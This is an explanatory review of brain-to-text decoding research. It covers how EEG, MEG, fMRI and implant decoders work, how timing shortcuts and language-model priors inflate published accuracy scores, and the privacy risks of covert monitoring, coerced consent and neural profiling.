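# Covert monitoring and profiling with brain-to-text decoders, and the safeguards proposed against them

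## How brain-to-text decoding works and why it could be misused

Brain-to-text decoding produces words or sentences from recordings of a person's brain activity. Researchers work on it mainly for people who have lost their speech to a brainstem stroke, a spinal cord injury or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the body. Many of these people can still compose complicated sentences but cannot speak them. Their current aids mostly rely on small remaining movements of the eyes, head or fingers, or on a helper who runs through the options, and produce fewer than 15 words a minute. Fluent speech runs at 150 to 200 (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026, *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*).

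A method that turns brain activity into words for someone who wants to be heard might also work on someone who doesn't. In *Promises but Also Perils*, Lavazza (2026) explains that a speech interface trained for one patient cannot currently be used on someone else, because its performance depends on that patient's signals, cooperation and training data, and on the setting. But researchers can reuse their knowledge of which signals hold useful information, how to record them, and how to train a system on them.

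Few people have severe speech-motor disorders, so selling brain-to-text decoders to patients may never repay the investment, and Sankaran and Chiong note that a sceptic could suspect some companies of wanting the data. They also caution against assuming that the technology will succeed as advertised. Some commentators once expected consumer genetic testing to sort society by genome, but so far it mostly hasn't.

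### Recording the brain

Every decoder starts from a recording of brain activity, and the recording device largely determines whether anyone could use the decoder in secret. The table lists the four main options, with example set-ups from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

| Method | What it measures | Example set-up | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
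| EEG (electroencephalography) | Electrical signals at the scalp | 128 electrodes, 1,024 readings a second | A cap or headset; some versions sit around or inside the ear |
| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic fields outside the head | 208 sensors, 1,000 readings a second | Usually a fixed helmet in a magnetically shielded room |
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Blood oxygen, which changes with neural activity | One image of the brain every 2 seconds, in cubes 2.6 mm wide | A large scanner |
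| Implanted electrodes | Electrical activity on or inside the cortex, down to the firing of nearby neurons | 256 microelectrodes, 30,000 readings a second | Surgery |

None of these methods is best at everything. EEG tracks rapid changes, but each electrode picks up mixed activity from many places in the brain, along with eye movements and muscle twitches. fMRI locates activity much more precisely but tracks its timing poorly, because the blood response lags behind the neurons and, at normal speaking speed, five to seven words go by between images. Implants record close to the source but cover only the patch of cortex where they are placed.

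Covert monitoring is more plausible with EEG than with MRI or conventional MEG, which people can't undergo without noticing. EEG is portable, and companies already sell headsets that estimate how tired or focused the wearer is. Wearers would know they had a headset on, but they might not know that it records their brain activity or what happens to the recordings afterwards.

People know when they receive a brain implant, but they can't take it off at the end of the day. Yang and colleagues list one participant whose implanted speech system ran for more than 3,800 hours of independent home use, including idle time.

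### From signal to sentence

Building a decoder requires brain recordings paired with the corresponding text. Pairing is easiest when the text comes from an external source, such as an audiobook, because researchers know every word and when the volunteer heard it. The LibriBrain dataset, for example, pairs 52 hours of audiobook listening with one person's MEG recordings. For imagined speech, researchers have to show a prompt and ask the volunteer to say it silently, and they can't be sure the volunteer did exactly that.

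A model then links the signal to text. *EEGHyena2* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) is a fairly typical example for reading. Volunteers read sentences while an eye tracker logs which word they are looking at. The EEG from each gaze becomes 840 numbers, the strength of the signal in eight frequency bands at 105 electrodes. A neural network learns to match those numbers against a fixed list of 23,890 words and keeps the twenty best candidates for each position, along with its estimates of the word's part of speech.

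The candidates then go to a language model, a program that has processed a huge amount of text and can assign a probability to any string of words. Zhou and Liu's system uses Llama-2, an off-the-shelf model, to score the candidates in context. A search procedure fills in short words that the reader's eyes skipped and outputs the sentence with the best total score.

Decoders for brain implants often predict speech sounds, which a language model assembles into words. A semantic decoder recovers meaning instead, so its output may convey the gist in entirely different words.

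The logic behind all this fits in one line, known as Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{signal}) \;\propto\; P(\text{signal} \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{text})$$

The left side is the probability of a given text given the recording, which is what the decoder needs to find. On the right, $P(\text{signal} \mid \text{text})$ is how well the recording fits that text, and $P(\text{text})$ is how likely the text was before considering the recording. The full rule also divides by $P(\text{signal})$, but that number is the same for every candidate text, so it doesn't affect which text is most probable. *Brain-to-text* (Herff et al., 2015) applied this method from speech recognition to recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, choosing the word sequence that makes the product on the right largest.

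Many networks learn the left side directly instead of computing the two factors separately. But some fMRI decoders follow the formula almost literally. In those decoders, a language model generates possible continuations of the sentence, and a second model predicts the brain's response to each one and scores it by how well the prediction matches the actual recording.

A decoder's language model can override the evidence from the brain. Suppose the text so far is "I went to the", and the candidates for the next word are "store" and "stone". The recording fits "stone" twice as well, but the language model rates "store" a hundred times likelier. The decoder multiplies these ratios, so "store" wins by 50 to 1. With a much sharper recording that fitted "stone" ten thousand times better, "stone" would win by 100 to 1. If the recording is pure noise, every candidate fits it equally well, and the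 decoder outputs whatever the language model rates most probable, which will still be good English.

This happens in practice, at least with EEG. Zhou and Liu ran a control in which Llama-2 got no EEG, only the first word of the sentence and a length limit. The control scored 20.8 on BLEU-1, and their full decoder scored 21.4. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct text, with a penalty for output that is too short. The decoder did better than the control on a measure of word order, but most of its extra matches were function words like "the" and the first word it had been given. Beyond that first word, every system they tried recovered fewer than 3% of the words that carry the content.

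Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, replacing the EEG with random noise in both training and testing. They tested eight models on ZuCo, the reading dataset that much of this research relies on (and one of the two that Zhou and Liu used), and could not statistically distinguish the scores with noise from those with EEG. One model scored 13.8 with EEG and 14.2 with noise.

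Their study also explains why many published scores are much higher. Evaluators often use a shortcut called teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct previous words at every step. No real user could do this. It raised the same model's score to 39.1 with EEG and 39.5 with noise. Output from noise can also read smoothly. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) reports that *GLIM*, an earlier decoder, produced grammatical nonsense such as "He was the wife of..." when given noise.

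EEG carries some information about language. Zhang and colleagues recorded new data from volunteers who silently recalled the same sentences repeatedly over several days. A representation derived from the EEG had a correlation of about 0.15 with the sentence's meaning, compared with 0.06 when the same model was given noise. That correlation is small, and finding it on repeated sentences is far from writing out a new one. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) also reports controls in which keywords recovered from EEG improve the final sentence beyond what the language model produces alone. Together, the evidence fits a weak EEG signal combined with a language model's strong expectations about likely text.

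Noise seems to be the main obstacle for recordings from outside the skull. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy rises quickly when they average the responses to several presentations of the same word. This helps in a laboratory, but a person under covert observation is unlikely to hear or think the same word repeatedly.

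So a fluent transcript is, on its own, poor evidence of what someone was thinking. But an employer or interrogator who doesn't know how much of the text the language model supplied might treat a sentence the model mostly wrote as the person's own thought. Lavazza argues that even a wrong inference about someone's thoughts can be intrusive when others treat it as reliable.

### Perceived content, attempted speech and inner speech

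The formula doesn't care what the person was doing during the recording. For privacy it matters a great deal.

Perceived content is what a person is currently seeing, hearing or reading. If someone is listening to a podcast, the podcast is the perceived content, and anyone with the same episode could check the decoder's output against it.

Attempted speech means trying to speak, even when paralysis prevents any sound or movement. For example, a woman who can't move her mouth after a stroke is attempting speech when she tries to ask the nurse for water. She wants to say the words aloud, which is why Sankaran and Chiong base their ethics of decoding on the intent to communicate.

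Inner speech is the words a person says silently to themselves without trying to move the mouth, such as when rehearsing a phone call before dialling. It is one kind of internal content, which also includes things a person imagines or remembers without an outside stimulus. Most people who fear "mind reading" are presumably thinking of internal content.

These categories can overlap in practice. People often sound out words in their heads while they read, so a recording of reading can contain some inner speech, and researchers can't tell from an instruction to read carefully whether a given reader did so. Yang and colleagues also describe motor-cortex recordings from four people in which the patterns for words were similar across attempted, inner and perceived speech, though weaker for inner speech. The recordings also contained a separate signal of the intention to move, which helped distinguish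 attempted from inner speech.

### Reading a thought and profiling a person

Brain recordings can reveal more than words. Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, distinguishes between a narrow and a broad sense of mental privacy. The narrow sense concerns decoding what someone is currently thinking, feeling, intending, remembering or perceiving. The broad sense concerns using brain data to statistically infer facts about the person, such as a personality trait, a risk of psychiatric illness or a level of fatigue.

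His example of the broad sense is a marker of depression risk that software computes from EEG frequencies. The marker reveals something intimate without giving anyone access to the person's thoughts.

*Content decoding* is inferring what a person is perceiving, thinking or intending at a given moment. *Neural profiling* is inferring lasting or general facts about them, such as identity, illness or fatigue, from brain data. The two differ in whether anyone recovers the content of a mental state. Inferring fatigue therefore counts as profiling, even though fatigue is temporary, because being tired has no content in that sense. Monitoring in workplaces or prisons could involve either.

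Ienca argues that covert monitoring and profiling do different kinds of harm. Access to someone's present thoughts is objectionable more or less regardless of what happens next. He grants that a decoder's output is always a model's guess at meaning rather than a direct view of a thought, but answers that reading a stranger's diary also takes interpretation and still wrongs the writer. A profile does harm when someone uses it to sort people, set prices or refuse them a job.

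A device that poses little risk of unwanted language decoding can therefore still be used for profiling. An implant that decodes only attempted speech could also supply a long record of how a patient's disease is progressing or how they respond to medication, even without decoding a single sentence. EEG's weakness at decoding language offers little protection against profiling, which doesn't require sentences. Ienca expects the boundary between decoding and profiling to become easier to cross as decoding moves to large general-purpose models, since developers could retrain the same architecture to infer a trait instead of a sentence.

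### Three ways consent can be missing

Non-consensual monitoring is content decoding or neural profiling that the person has not agreed to. It can happen in three ways, which require quite different equipment.

Covert monitoring, in which the person may not know they are being recorded, depends most on the hardware. Electrodes in headphones are the most likely means, and the aim is more likely to be profiling than decoding language, because little language can currently be recovered from EEG.

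A person may know they are being monitored and still have no real choice. Lavazza describes employers who require staff to wear neural monitors for fatigue and attention in the name of safety. Staff are not physically forced to wear them, but refusing harms them professionally, and he asks how voluntary their participation would be. This kind of monitoring doesn't need to be hidden, so even a scanner could be used. It is hard to say how much pressure makes consent invalid, and no feature of the device can settle that question.

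Or the person may have agreed to something else. Someone might accept a device that decodes their inner speech while it is switched on and still object to continuous recording, long-term storage or the use of their data to train other systems. Lavazza insists that people who accept some privacy risk in order to communicate do not waive their privacy in general. This kind of misuse may be the easiest of the three, because the recording already exists and a new use requires only new software. It can also happen years later, with a better decoder than the one the person knew about when they consented.

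Some developers want to design decoders that rule out such uses. *SYNAPSE* (Murhekar and Mishra, 2026) decodes only what a person sees and keeps the raw EEG on the user's device, though some versions send words derived from the EEG to outside language models. Full local-only processing means running every decoding step, including the language model, on the user's device, so that no brain data leave it. The perceived-only limit means training and using the decoder only on what a person sees, hears or reads, not on their internal content.

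## How much decoders can recover today

A decoder's accuracy means little unless the reader knows the task, the vocabulary, the number of people tested and the score expected from guessing. Picking the right clip from a list of recordings is much easier than writing out a sentence, though both can produce text. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret each published score within its own test and don't pool scores from different tasks.

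### Implants and attempted speech

Implants give by far the best results. Researchers usually report these results as a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. One wrong word in a ten-word sentence gives a rate of 10%. The rate can exceed 100% if the decoder adds enough extra words.

Researchers compare recent systems on two public sets of recordings, Brain-to-Text '24 and '25. Each comes from one person with paralysis, who saw a sentence on a screen and tried to say it after a cue. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?*, describe the '24 set as 12,100 sentences that participant T12 attempted over 25 sessions, at about 62 words a minute. The '25 set has 10,948 sentences from participant T15, recorded over 45 sessions with 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that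 controls speech.

*MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate of 6.9% on 1,200 of T12's sentences held out of training. On T15's 1,450 test sentences, it reports 3.6% for the benchmark's public part and 3.9% for the private part. BIT, an earlier system of the same general type, had error rates of 15.7% for T12 and 11.1% on T15's public part.

MAS-BIT has three components that share one small language model. One drafts a sentence from the neural features, another drafts a sentence from the estimated probability of each speech sound, and the third combines the drafts while also using the brain recording. The third component got 26 of T12's sentences and 38 of T15's right even though no recombination of the drafts could have produced the correct answer. All of these successes disappeared when the researchers blanked out its direct neural input, which is good evidence that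 it draws on the recording and doesn't just correct the English in the drafts.

Two Wizwand leaderboard pages list lower error rates for other versions of BIT: 5.1% on *Speech Decoding on Brain-to-Text 2024 (hold-out)* and 1.76% on *Brain-to-Text on Brain-to-Text 2025 (hold-out set)*.

The benchmarks use stored recordings, and MAS-BIT needs the complete sentence before it starts, but live decoding is about as accurate. T15's own system works in real time with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Its error rate was 9.8% at first and later averaged 2.5% for sentences copied from a screen and 3.7% in conversation, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review of the field.

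So an implant can transcribe nearly everything that at least one person tries to say. T12 and T15 each supplied more than 8,000 sentences of training data, and both were trying to make themselves understood. These figures don't cover inner speech. An average can also hide errors on the words that matter most to an eavesdropper. *Word-Level Error Analysis in Decoding Systems* (Huang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of implant decoders differs markedly between frequent and rare words, and most names of people and places are rare.

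### Ranking words with MEG and EEG

For decoders that don't require surgery, researchers mostly test a task easier than transcription. A volunteer hears or reads a text, and for each word the decoder ranks a fixed list of candidates. The usual score, balanced top-10 accuracy, measures how often the correct word is among the ten highest-ranked candidates, with the same credit whether it ranks first or tenth. Researchers calculate the score separately for each word in the vocabulary and then average the results, so a common word like "the" counts no more than "night". Guessing scores 20% with 50 candidates and 4% with 250. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) uses balanced top-10 accuracy to compare entries in a public contest.

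*Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* is the largest study of this kind. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained the same type of network on nine EEG or MEG datasets from 723 people who read or listened to text in English, French or Dutch. With the 250 most frequent words as candidates, the correct word was among the network's top 10 guesses 37% of the time on the best dataset. With 50 candidates, the network ranked the correct word first 20% of the time, compared with 39.5% for an implant in an earlier study.

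Decoding worked better with MEG than with EEG, and better when volunteers read than when they listened. The evidence for the difference between MEG and EEG is weaker, because no two datasets used the same text with both devices. In one example of what such scores mean in practice, a volunteer heard "Sherlock Holmes sat up with a whistle" and the decoder produced "Sherlock Holmes stretched up on the wall".

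D'Ascoli and colleagues found that recording each person for longer helped more than recording more people. *LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) therefore extended the LibriBrain recordings to about 80 hours of MEG from one volunteer and added about 40 minutes from each of 32 others. Everyone listened to Sherlock Holmes audiobooks, and the main volunteer also heard podcasts and sentences designed to cover the sounds of English.

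The baseline decoder, MEG-XL, had an average top-10 accuracy of 47.2% among 50 candidates for the main volunteer. Including that volunteer's 80 hours of data in training raised accuracy for the other 32 people by about 15 percentage points. Cutting the data from some of those people to about 10 minutes each made no significant difference.

Yang and Duan (2026), in *Technical Report on RUNE*, raised the average for the main volunteer to 64.1%. Correcting two errors in the baseline's released code accounted for 7.2 points of the gain. They also found that averages can hide a bias towards certain words. In a retrained version of the baseline, "the", "of", "we", "for" and "she" never reached the top ten, while "were" reached it for 43% of test words. A better ranking rule fixed this but barely changed how often the correct word came first.

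RUNE's score comes from one person, and Yang and Duan chose the final version from 20 candidates partly by its score on the test data, which tends to inflate the result. A larger problem with most of the MEG and EEG word scores above comes from how researchers cut up the recordings.

### How word timing inflated the scores

D'Ascoli and colleagues cut a three-second window from the recording at the start of each word. One network processed each window, and a second network then processed all the windows in a sentence together. The second network raised accuracy by about half, apparently because the surrounding words helped identify each one.

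Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found another explanation. People usually say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. Suppose word $i$ starts at time $t_i$ and the next word starts $d$ seconds later. If $x_i(s)$ is the signal $s$ seconds into the first word's window, then wherever the windows overlap

$$x_{i+1}(s) = x_i(s + d)$$

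The second window contains the same data as the first, shifted by $d$. A network that receives both can recover $d$ by finding the shift at which they match.

For example, suppose "the" starts at 10.00 seconds and the next word at 10.15 seconds. A blink at 11.00 seconds appears 1.00 second into the first window and 0.85 seconds into the second. The difference, 0.15 seconds, is roughly how long "the" lasted. Few words are that short, so the network can rule out most of the list without using any information about language in the brain.

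In the LibriBrain100 recordings, nearly all neighbouring windows overlapped, sharing about 91% of their data on average. The interval between the starts of two words correlated at 0.90 with the length of the first word.

To find out how much this mattered, Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the MEG with a synthetic signal unrelated to the brain or the audiobook. They cut it at the same word onsets, so the windows overlapped as before. The table gives the share of words that each version ranked first out of 50, where guessing would score 2%.

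| What the network received | Correct word ranked first |
|---|---|
| MEG, all words in a sentence together | 22.3% |
| Synthetic signal with the same overlaps | 22.0% |
| Only the intervals between words | 22.9% |
| MEG, one word at a time | 9.5% |
| Synthetic signal without overlaps | 5.8% |

Almost all of the benefit of processing a sentence's words together also appeared with a synthetic signal that contained no brain activity. Decoding from the synthetic signal was still better than guessing after the overlaps were removed, possibly because the network could still count the words in each sentence.

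One pattern in the original study fits this explanation. In two of its nine datasets, volunteers read words shown on a screen at a fixed pace, so timing carried no information about the words. Those were also the only two datasets in which processing a sentence's words together did not help.

In *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with EEG as well as MEG. When they replaced the recordings with random noise but kept the word timings, top-10 accuracy was 63.2%, against 63.7% with real recordings. When they filled each window with a single number, the length of the word, accuracy was 60.9% with 50 candidates and 29.8% with 250. Filling every window with the same number reduced these scores to 21.6% and 4.4%, close to guessing.

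They also found two other ways for timing to leak into the input:

- **The number of words in a sentence.** A network that receives one window per word can count them. One-word sentences are often "yes" or "okay", so the count alone narrows the options. In a test where Zhang, Li and colleagues had already blurred the word onsets, regrouping the words into fixed blocks of 50 cut accuracy from 28.2% to 15.2%.
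- **The length of a sentence in seconds.** Some networks label each moment of the input with its position, so the last label reveals how long the sentence lasted. If the network has already processed the same sentence from other people, it can identify the sentence by its length. In this test, noise produced an error rate of 24% for speech sounds, while real brain recordings produced 36%.

The last result casts particular doubt on claims about decoding new people, because researchers often play everyone the same stories. The LibriBrain100 transfer result may have a related weakness. Jayalath and Parker Jones trained a network on synthetic signals with the main volunteer's word timings, then tested it on synthetic signals with word timings from the other 32 people's recordings. It did about as well as a network that used everyone's MEG. So typical word lengths may explain some of the apparent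 transfer between brains.

RUNE has the same problem. Yang and Duan acknowledge that its overlapping windows expose timing cues, which makes it unclear how much of the 64.1% reflects brain activity.

Jayalath and Parker Jones also checked Brain2Qwerty, which decodes sentences from MEG while people type them, and it passed this kind of control. It identified 34.9% of characters from real recordings but only 6.8% from synthetic ones; guessing would get about 3.5%. But typing involves moving the fingers, so the result is little evidence of how well a decoder would work on someone who is sitting still. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested only EEG and MEG, and it is an open question whether fMRI has its own shortcuts.

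### What remained after correction

Removing the shortcut improved sentence decoding. Jayalath and Parker Jones trained a smaller network to process each word separately, so that it had to rely on the brain signal, and then combined its output with a language model. They tested it on 100 short sentences of the kind a hospital patient might need, using a vocabulary of 92 words. They assembled each sentence from brain recordings of the main LibriBrain100 volunteer hearing the individual words in other contexts, so nobody had heard the sentences themselves.

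The language model alone had a word error rate of 73.8%. Adding one brain recording per word reduced it to 65.6%, and using five reduced it to 36.6%. With five recordings, 26% of the sentences were entirely correct.

Two controls suggest that the improvement came from the brain. Replacing the five recordings with noise raised the error rate to 97.1%, and assigning the decoder's outputs to the wrong words raised it to 88.3%. Both rates are higher than the language model's alone, presumably because false evidence steered it away from likely sentences. By comparison, *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues, 2026) puts the best earlier error rate for non-invasive sentence decoding at 88%, though on a different test.

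Zhang, Li and colleagues used a stricter test and got much weaker results. They cut the recordings into windows at fixed intervals, so the decoder wasn't told when words or sentences began. In one MEG dataset and one EEG dataset, the decoder then ranked words little better from real recordings than from noise. Real recordings kept a small but measurable advantage only in LibriBrain, which has many hours of data from one person. For whole sentences, the decoder did not consistently do better with real recordings than with noise in any dataset.

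These findings are compatible. MEG signals contain some information about individual words, and it becomes useful when researchers supply the word onsets, combine several recordings and restrict the vocabulary. Without that help, decoders currently recover very little of it.

### Matching speech with fMRI

fMRI is too slow to separate individual words easily, so Collas, Jalouzot and colleagues (2026), in *Cephalonauts One*, tested longer stretches of speech. Three volunteers each spent 30 hours in a scanner listening to a French podcast of real-life stories. The decoder received fMRI data from a session that it had not trained on, and ranked about 2,000 ten-second clips of the audio from that session.

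The correct clip was among the top ten between 22.3% and 27.3% of the time, depending on the volunteer, compared with about 0.5% for guessing. The typical rank of the correct clip was between 44th and 68th. The test is demanding because many of the clips share a speaker and a topic. A decoder also gets no credit for picking the clip next to the correct one, even though the two start only about two seconds apart and it has found nearly the right passage.

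Accuracy was still rising after 30 hours of data per person, so 27% is unlikely to be the limit. But this decoder can only pick a clip from a list prepared in advance, not generate words, and nobody has a list of recordings for a private thought.

### From a benchmark to a monitor

Each of these tests gives the decoder help that a monitor would not have.

| Test | People | Result | Comparison | What the decoder receives in advance |
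|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing attempted speech from implants (Zhang, He and colleagues) | 2 | 6.9% word errors for T12; 3.6% and 3.9% for T15 | 15.7% for T12 and 11.1% for T15 with an earlier system | The stretch of recording that belongs to each sentence |
| Ranking 50 heard words with MEG (Yang and Duan) | 1 | 64.1% in the top ten | 20% by guessing | The start of each word and the list of words |
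| Assembling sentences from 92 heard words with MEG (Jayalath and Parker Jones) | 1 | 65.6% word errors; 36.6% with five recordings per word | 73.8% with the language model alone | The start of each word, the number of words, the list of words and the setting |
| Finding a heard clip with fMRI (Collas and colleagues) | 3 | 22.3% to 27.3% in the top ten | About 0.5% by guessing | About 2,000 clips, including the correct one |

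A decoder that can rank fifty words still falls far short of transcription. Suppose a decoder puts the correct word in its top ten 64% of the time and its errors are independent. For an eight-word sentence, the chance that all eight lists contain the correct word is $0.64^8$, or about 3%. Even when they all do, the lists allow $10^8$ (100 million) different sentences. A language model would discard most of these, but it would choose among the rest based on what people usually say.

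The fixed list also excludes the hardest words from the score. In the datasets d'Ascoli and colleagues used, the 250 most frequent words make up 70% to 95% of the text. The excluded words include most of those from which an employer or an investigator could learn what a conversation was about. Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues chose word ranking for their contest because they consider open-vocabulary decoding still out of reach for non-invasive recordings of speech.

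Timing would be an immediate obstacle to covert monitoring. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained networks to find the start of each word in EEG and MEG recordings, to within 50 milliseconds. The networks found 61% of the true starts, but they correctly rejected only 43% of the moments when no word was starting. Finding the start and end of a sentence would not be enough. When the researchers simulated a detector that was right 90% of the time, the decoder still got more than 80% of the speech sounds wrong. Private thoughts also have no audio track to check the timing against.

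Combining repeated recordings also makes decoding much more accurate. D'Ascoli and colleagues reached nearly 80% top-10 accuracy on one dataset by averaging the predictions from eight responses to the same word. Özdogan and colleagues identified 64.1% of speech sounds when they combined 100 recordings of each sound, but only 24.1% when they combined ten. A monitor would rarely have such repeated recordings. People do return to the same worries, but to combine the right recordings, a monitor would already have to know when a person was having the same worry, which is most of what it is trying to find out.

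These laboratories worked hard to avoid noise in their recordings. The LibriBrain100 volunteers sat in a magnetically shielded room, and software corrected the recordings for head movements. Someone wearing an EEG headset at work talks, chews and turns around, and these movements add noise.

Accuracy also depends on the range of topics. Jayalath and Parker Jones gave their language model a one-line description of the setting, a patient making a short request to hospital staff. The error rate rose from 36.6% to 55.2% when they used a generic description instead. RUNE scored 70.8% on Sherlock Holmes, which supplied most of its training data, but 55.8% on podcasts. An observer who already knows roughly what someone is thinking about will get a better transcript, though it may mostly reflect what the observer expected.

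These obstacles protect people with implants less, because an implant can already transcribe attempted speech on the first try. For everyone else, no decoder described here can continuously transcribe private thoughts. But a monitor might not need a transcript, since it could flag people who seem to be thinking about a particular topic.

### False alarms when the topic is rare

In an invented example, an organisation scans 10,000 people, 10 of whom are thinking about a target topic. The detector flags 90% of those 10 people and 5% of the others. That is far more accurate than the non-invasive results above would support.

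The detector correctly flags 9 of the 10 people. It also flags 5% of the other 9,990, which is about 500 people. The chance that a flagged person was really thinking about the topic is

$$\frac{9}{9 + 499.5} \approx 1.8\%$$

So more than 98% of the alerts are false, even though the organisation could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the alerts to be correct.

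Testing the flagged people again would help if the errors were independent, leaving about 8 true alerts and 25 false ones. But the errors probably aren't independent, because whatever made someone's brain activity look suspicious the first time may still be there the second time. Continuous monitoring would flag more innocent people. If the detector ran eight times in a working day, with independent errors, it would wrongly flag about a third of them, roughly 3,400 people, at least once.

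Even a detector this poor could lead to the people it flags being questioned, losing a promotion or being refused entry. They would also find it hard to defend themselves because, unlike with a recorded phone call, there is no independent record of what they were thinking. An organisation that already distrusts someone could use an alert as a pretext for acting against them, and would have little reason to ask how often the detector is wrong.

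The monitor could also affect people it never flags. Staff who believe that a headset can detect disloyal thoughts may avoid certain subjects or stop talking to a union representative, whatever the device's real error rate.

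## Whether a person can be decoded without cooperating

The researchers at the University of Texas at Austin who built the best-known fMRI decoder have repeatedly reassured the public that it works only on people who cooperate. Cooperation can mean helping to collect the training data, which for fMRI means lying still in a scanner and following stories for hours. It can also mean not deliberately thinking about something else while the decoder is in use. If recordings of other people can replace most of the training data, refusing to help with training protects a person much less.

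### How the 2023 decoder works

The evidence for this reassurance comes from experiments reported in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023). Three volunteers each spent about 16 hours in a scanner listening to stories. The decoder then turned new recordings of the same people into continuous text, whereas earlier non-invasive decoders could only pick from a small set of letters, words or phrases.

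UT Austin's semantic decoder produces paraphrases. When a volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". According to UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), the output closely matches the intended meaning about half the time.

The researchers trained an encoding model for each volunteer, which predicts how that person's brain will respond to text. A language model converts the words into numbers that represent their meaning. Linear regression then finds the combination of those numbers that best predicts the activity in each voxel, one of the small cubes that make up an fMRI image.

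Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, explain how the decoder scores a candidate word sequence $S$ against a recording $R$. If $\hat R(S)$ is the response that the encoding model predicts, then, apart from a constant,

$$\log P(R \mid S) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(R-\hat R(S)\bigr)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bigl(R-\hat R(S)\bigr)$$

The score falls as the prediction differs more from the recording. $\Sigma$ describes how large the model's errors usually are in each voxel and how errors in different voxels vary together. A mismatch in a noisy voxel therefore lowers a candidate's score less than the same mismatch in a reliable one.

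The decoder cannot score every possible sentence because there are too many, so it keeps only a short list of the best word sequences so far and extends those. It repeats this procedure, called beam search, until the end of the scan.

The encoding model describes one particular brain, which is why the decoder initially seemed useless on anyone else.

### The two privacy tests

To test whether training a decoder requires the person's cooperation, Tang and colleagues decoded each volunteer's brain activity with a decoder trained on other people's data. At one point in the test story, the narrator meets a barefoot woman in tears. Decoders trained on the volunteers' own data produced three transcripts, two of which described a woman crying at about that point and one a girl who looked scared. The transcripts from decoders trained on other people's data described a small child, a drive to someone's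 house and a panic attack.

UT Austin News called results like these unintelligible. In fact they are ordinary English that has nothing to do with the story.

In an earlier conference abstract, *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2022) reported that decoders trained on other people did substantially worse, and took this as a sign that training requires cooperation. That conclusion was too broad, because they had not tested whether a decoder trained on other people could be adapted to a new person using a short recording of that person.

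In the other test, volunteers who already had a working decoder tried to defeat it while a story played, for example by thinking of animals or silently telling themselves a different story. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that these tactics easily and completely stopped the decoder from recovering what they heard.

Tang and colleagues played several speakers at once and told volunteers which one to follow, and the decoder recovered that speaker's words. This suggests that a semantic decoder can recover little of the speech a person hears while concentrating on something else.

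The resistance test is encouraging, but its conditions favored the person resisting. The volunteers knew when the decoder was running. They were hiding a story that the researchers were playing to them, whereas an eavesdropper would want private thoughts. Thinking of something else might hide those too, for as long as the person could keep it up. But the same decoder partly recovered stories that volunteers only imagined, so someone who resists by silently telling a story may reveal that story.

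### Borrowing a decoder from other people

People's brains have much the same specialised regions, but not in exactly the same places. Functional alignment therefore matches regions by their responses instead of their positions. If patches in two people's brains become active at the same moments of the same film, they probably handle similar information.

Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, used functional alignment to transfer the decoder between people. Each of three volunteers took a turn as the new person, with the other two as references. The procedure had three steps:

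1. The researchers trained a decoder for each reference participant on 10 hours of stories.
2. All three volunteers heard the same additional stories and watched the same silent films. A linear model, called a converter, learned to predict the activity of each voxel in a reference brain from the activity in the new person's brain.
3. The new person listened to a test story. The converter translated the recording into the responses expected from the reference brains, and the reference decoders turned those into text.

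Decoders trained on other people produced text that scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance when aligned to a new person with 70 minutes of stories, and 8.3 when aligned with 70 minutes of silent films. These scores were 60% and 54% of the 15.3 reached by a decoder trained on 10 hours of the person's own recordings. They were also higher than the scores of decoders trained from scratch on the same amount of data from the new person.

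These scores are based on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. "Chance" is the score of text that the language model writes without any brain data, so fluent English alone doesn't raise a score above chance. The number of standard deviations above chance shows how clearly the decoder beats chance, but it doesn't measure how much of the story the decoder gets right. For example, with a hypothetical chance average of 0.800 and a standard deviation of 0.002, a decoder 15.3 standard deviations above chance would score only about 0.831.

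Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* quotes an example of the decoder's output from the full study, which *Current Biology* published in February 2025. The speaker in the test story says she is a waitress at an ice cream parlour and knows it isn't where she wants to be. The decoder that was aligned using silent films produced "I was at a job I thought was boring", and went on to mention taking orders. It missed the ice cream but conveyed dissatisfaction with the job, which would probably interest an employer.

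Tang and Huth stress that alignment still requires a cooperative person. They also warn that using films obscures the connection between the data a person provides and what someone can later decode. A volunteer who agrees to watch an hour of Pixar shorts has little reason to suspect that the recording could help decode language from their brain.

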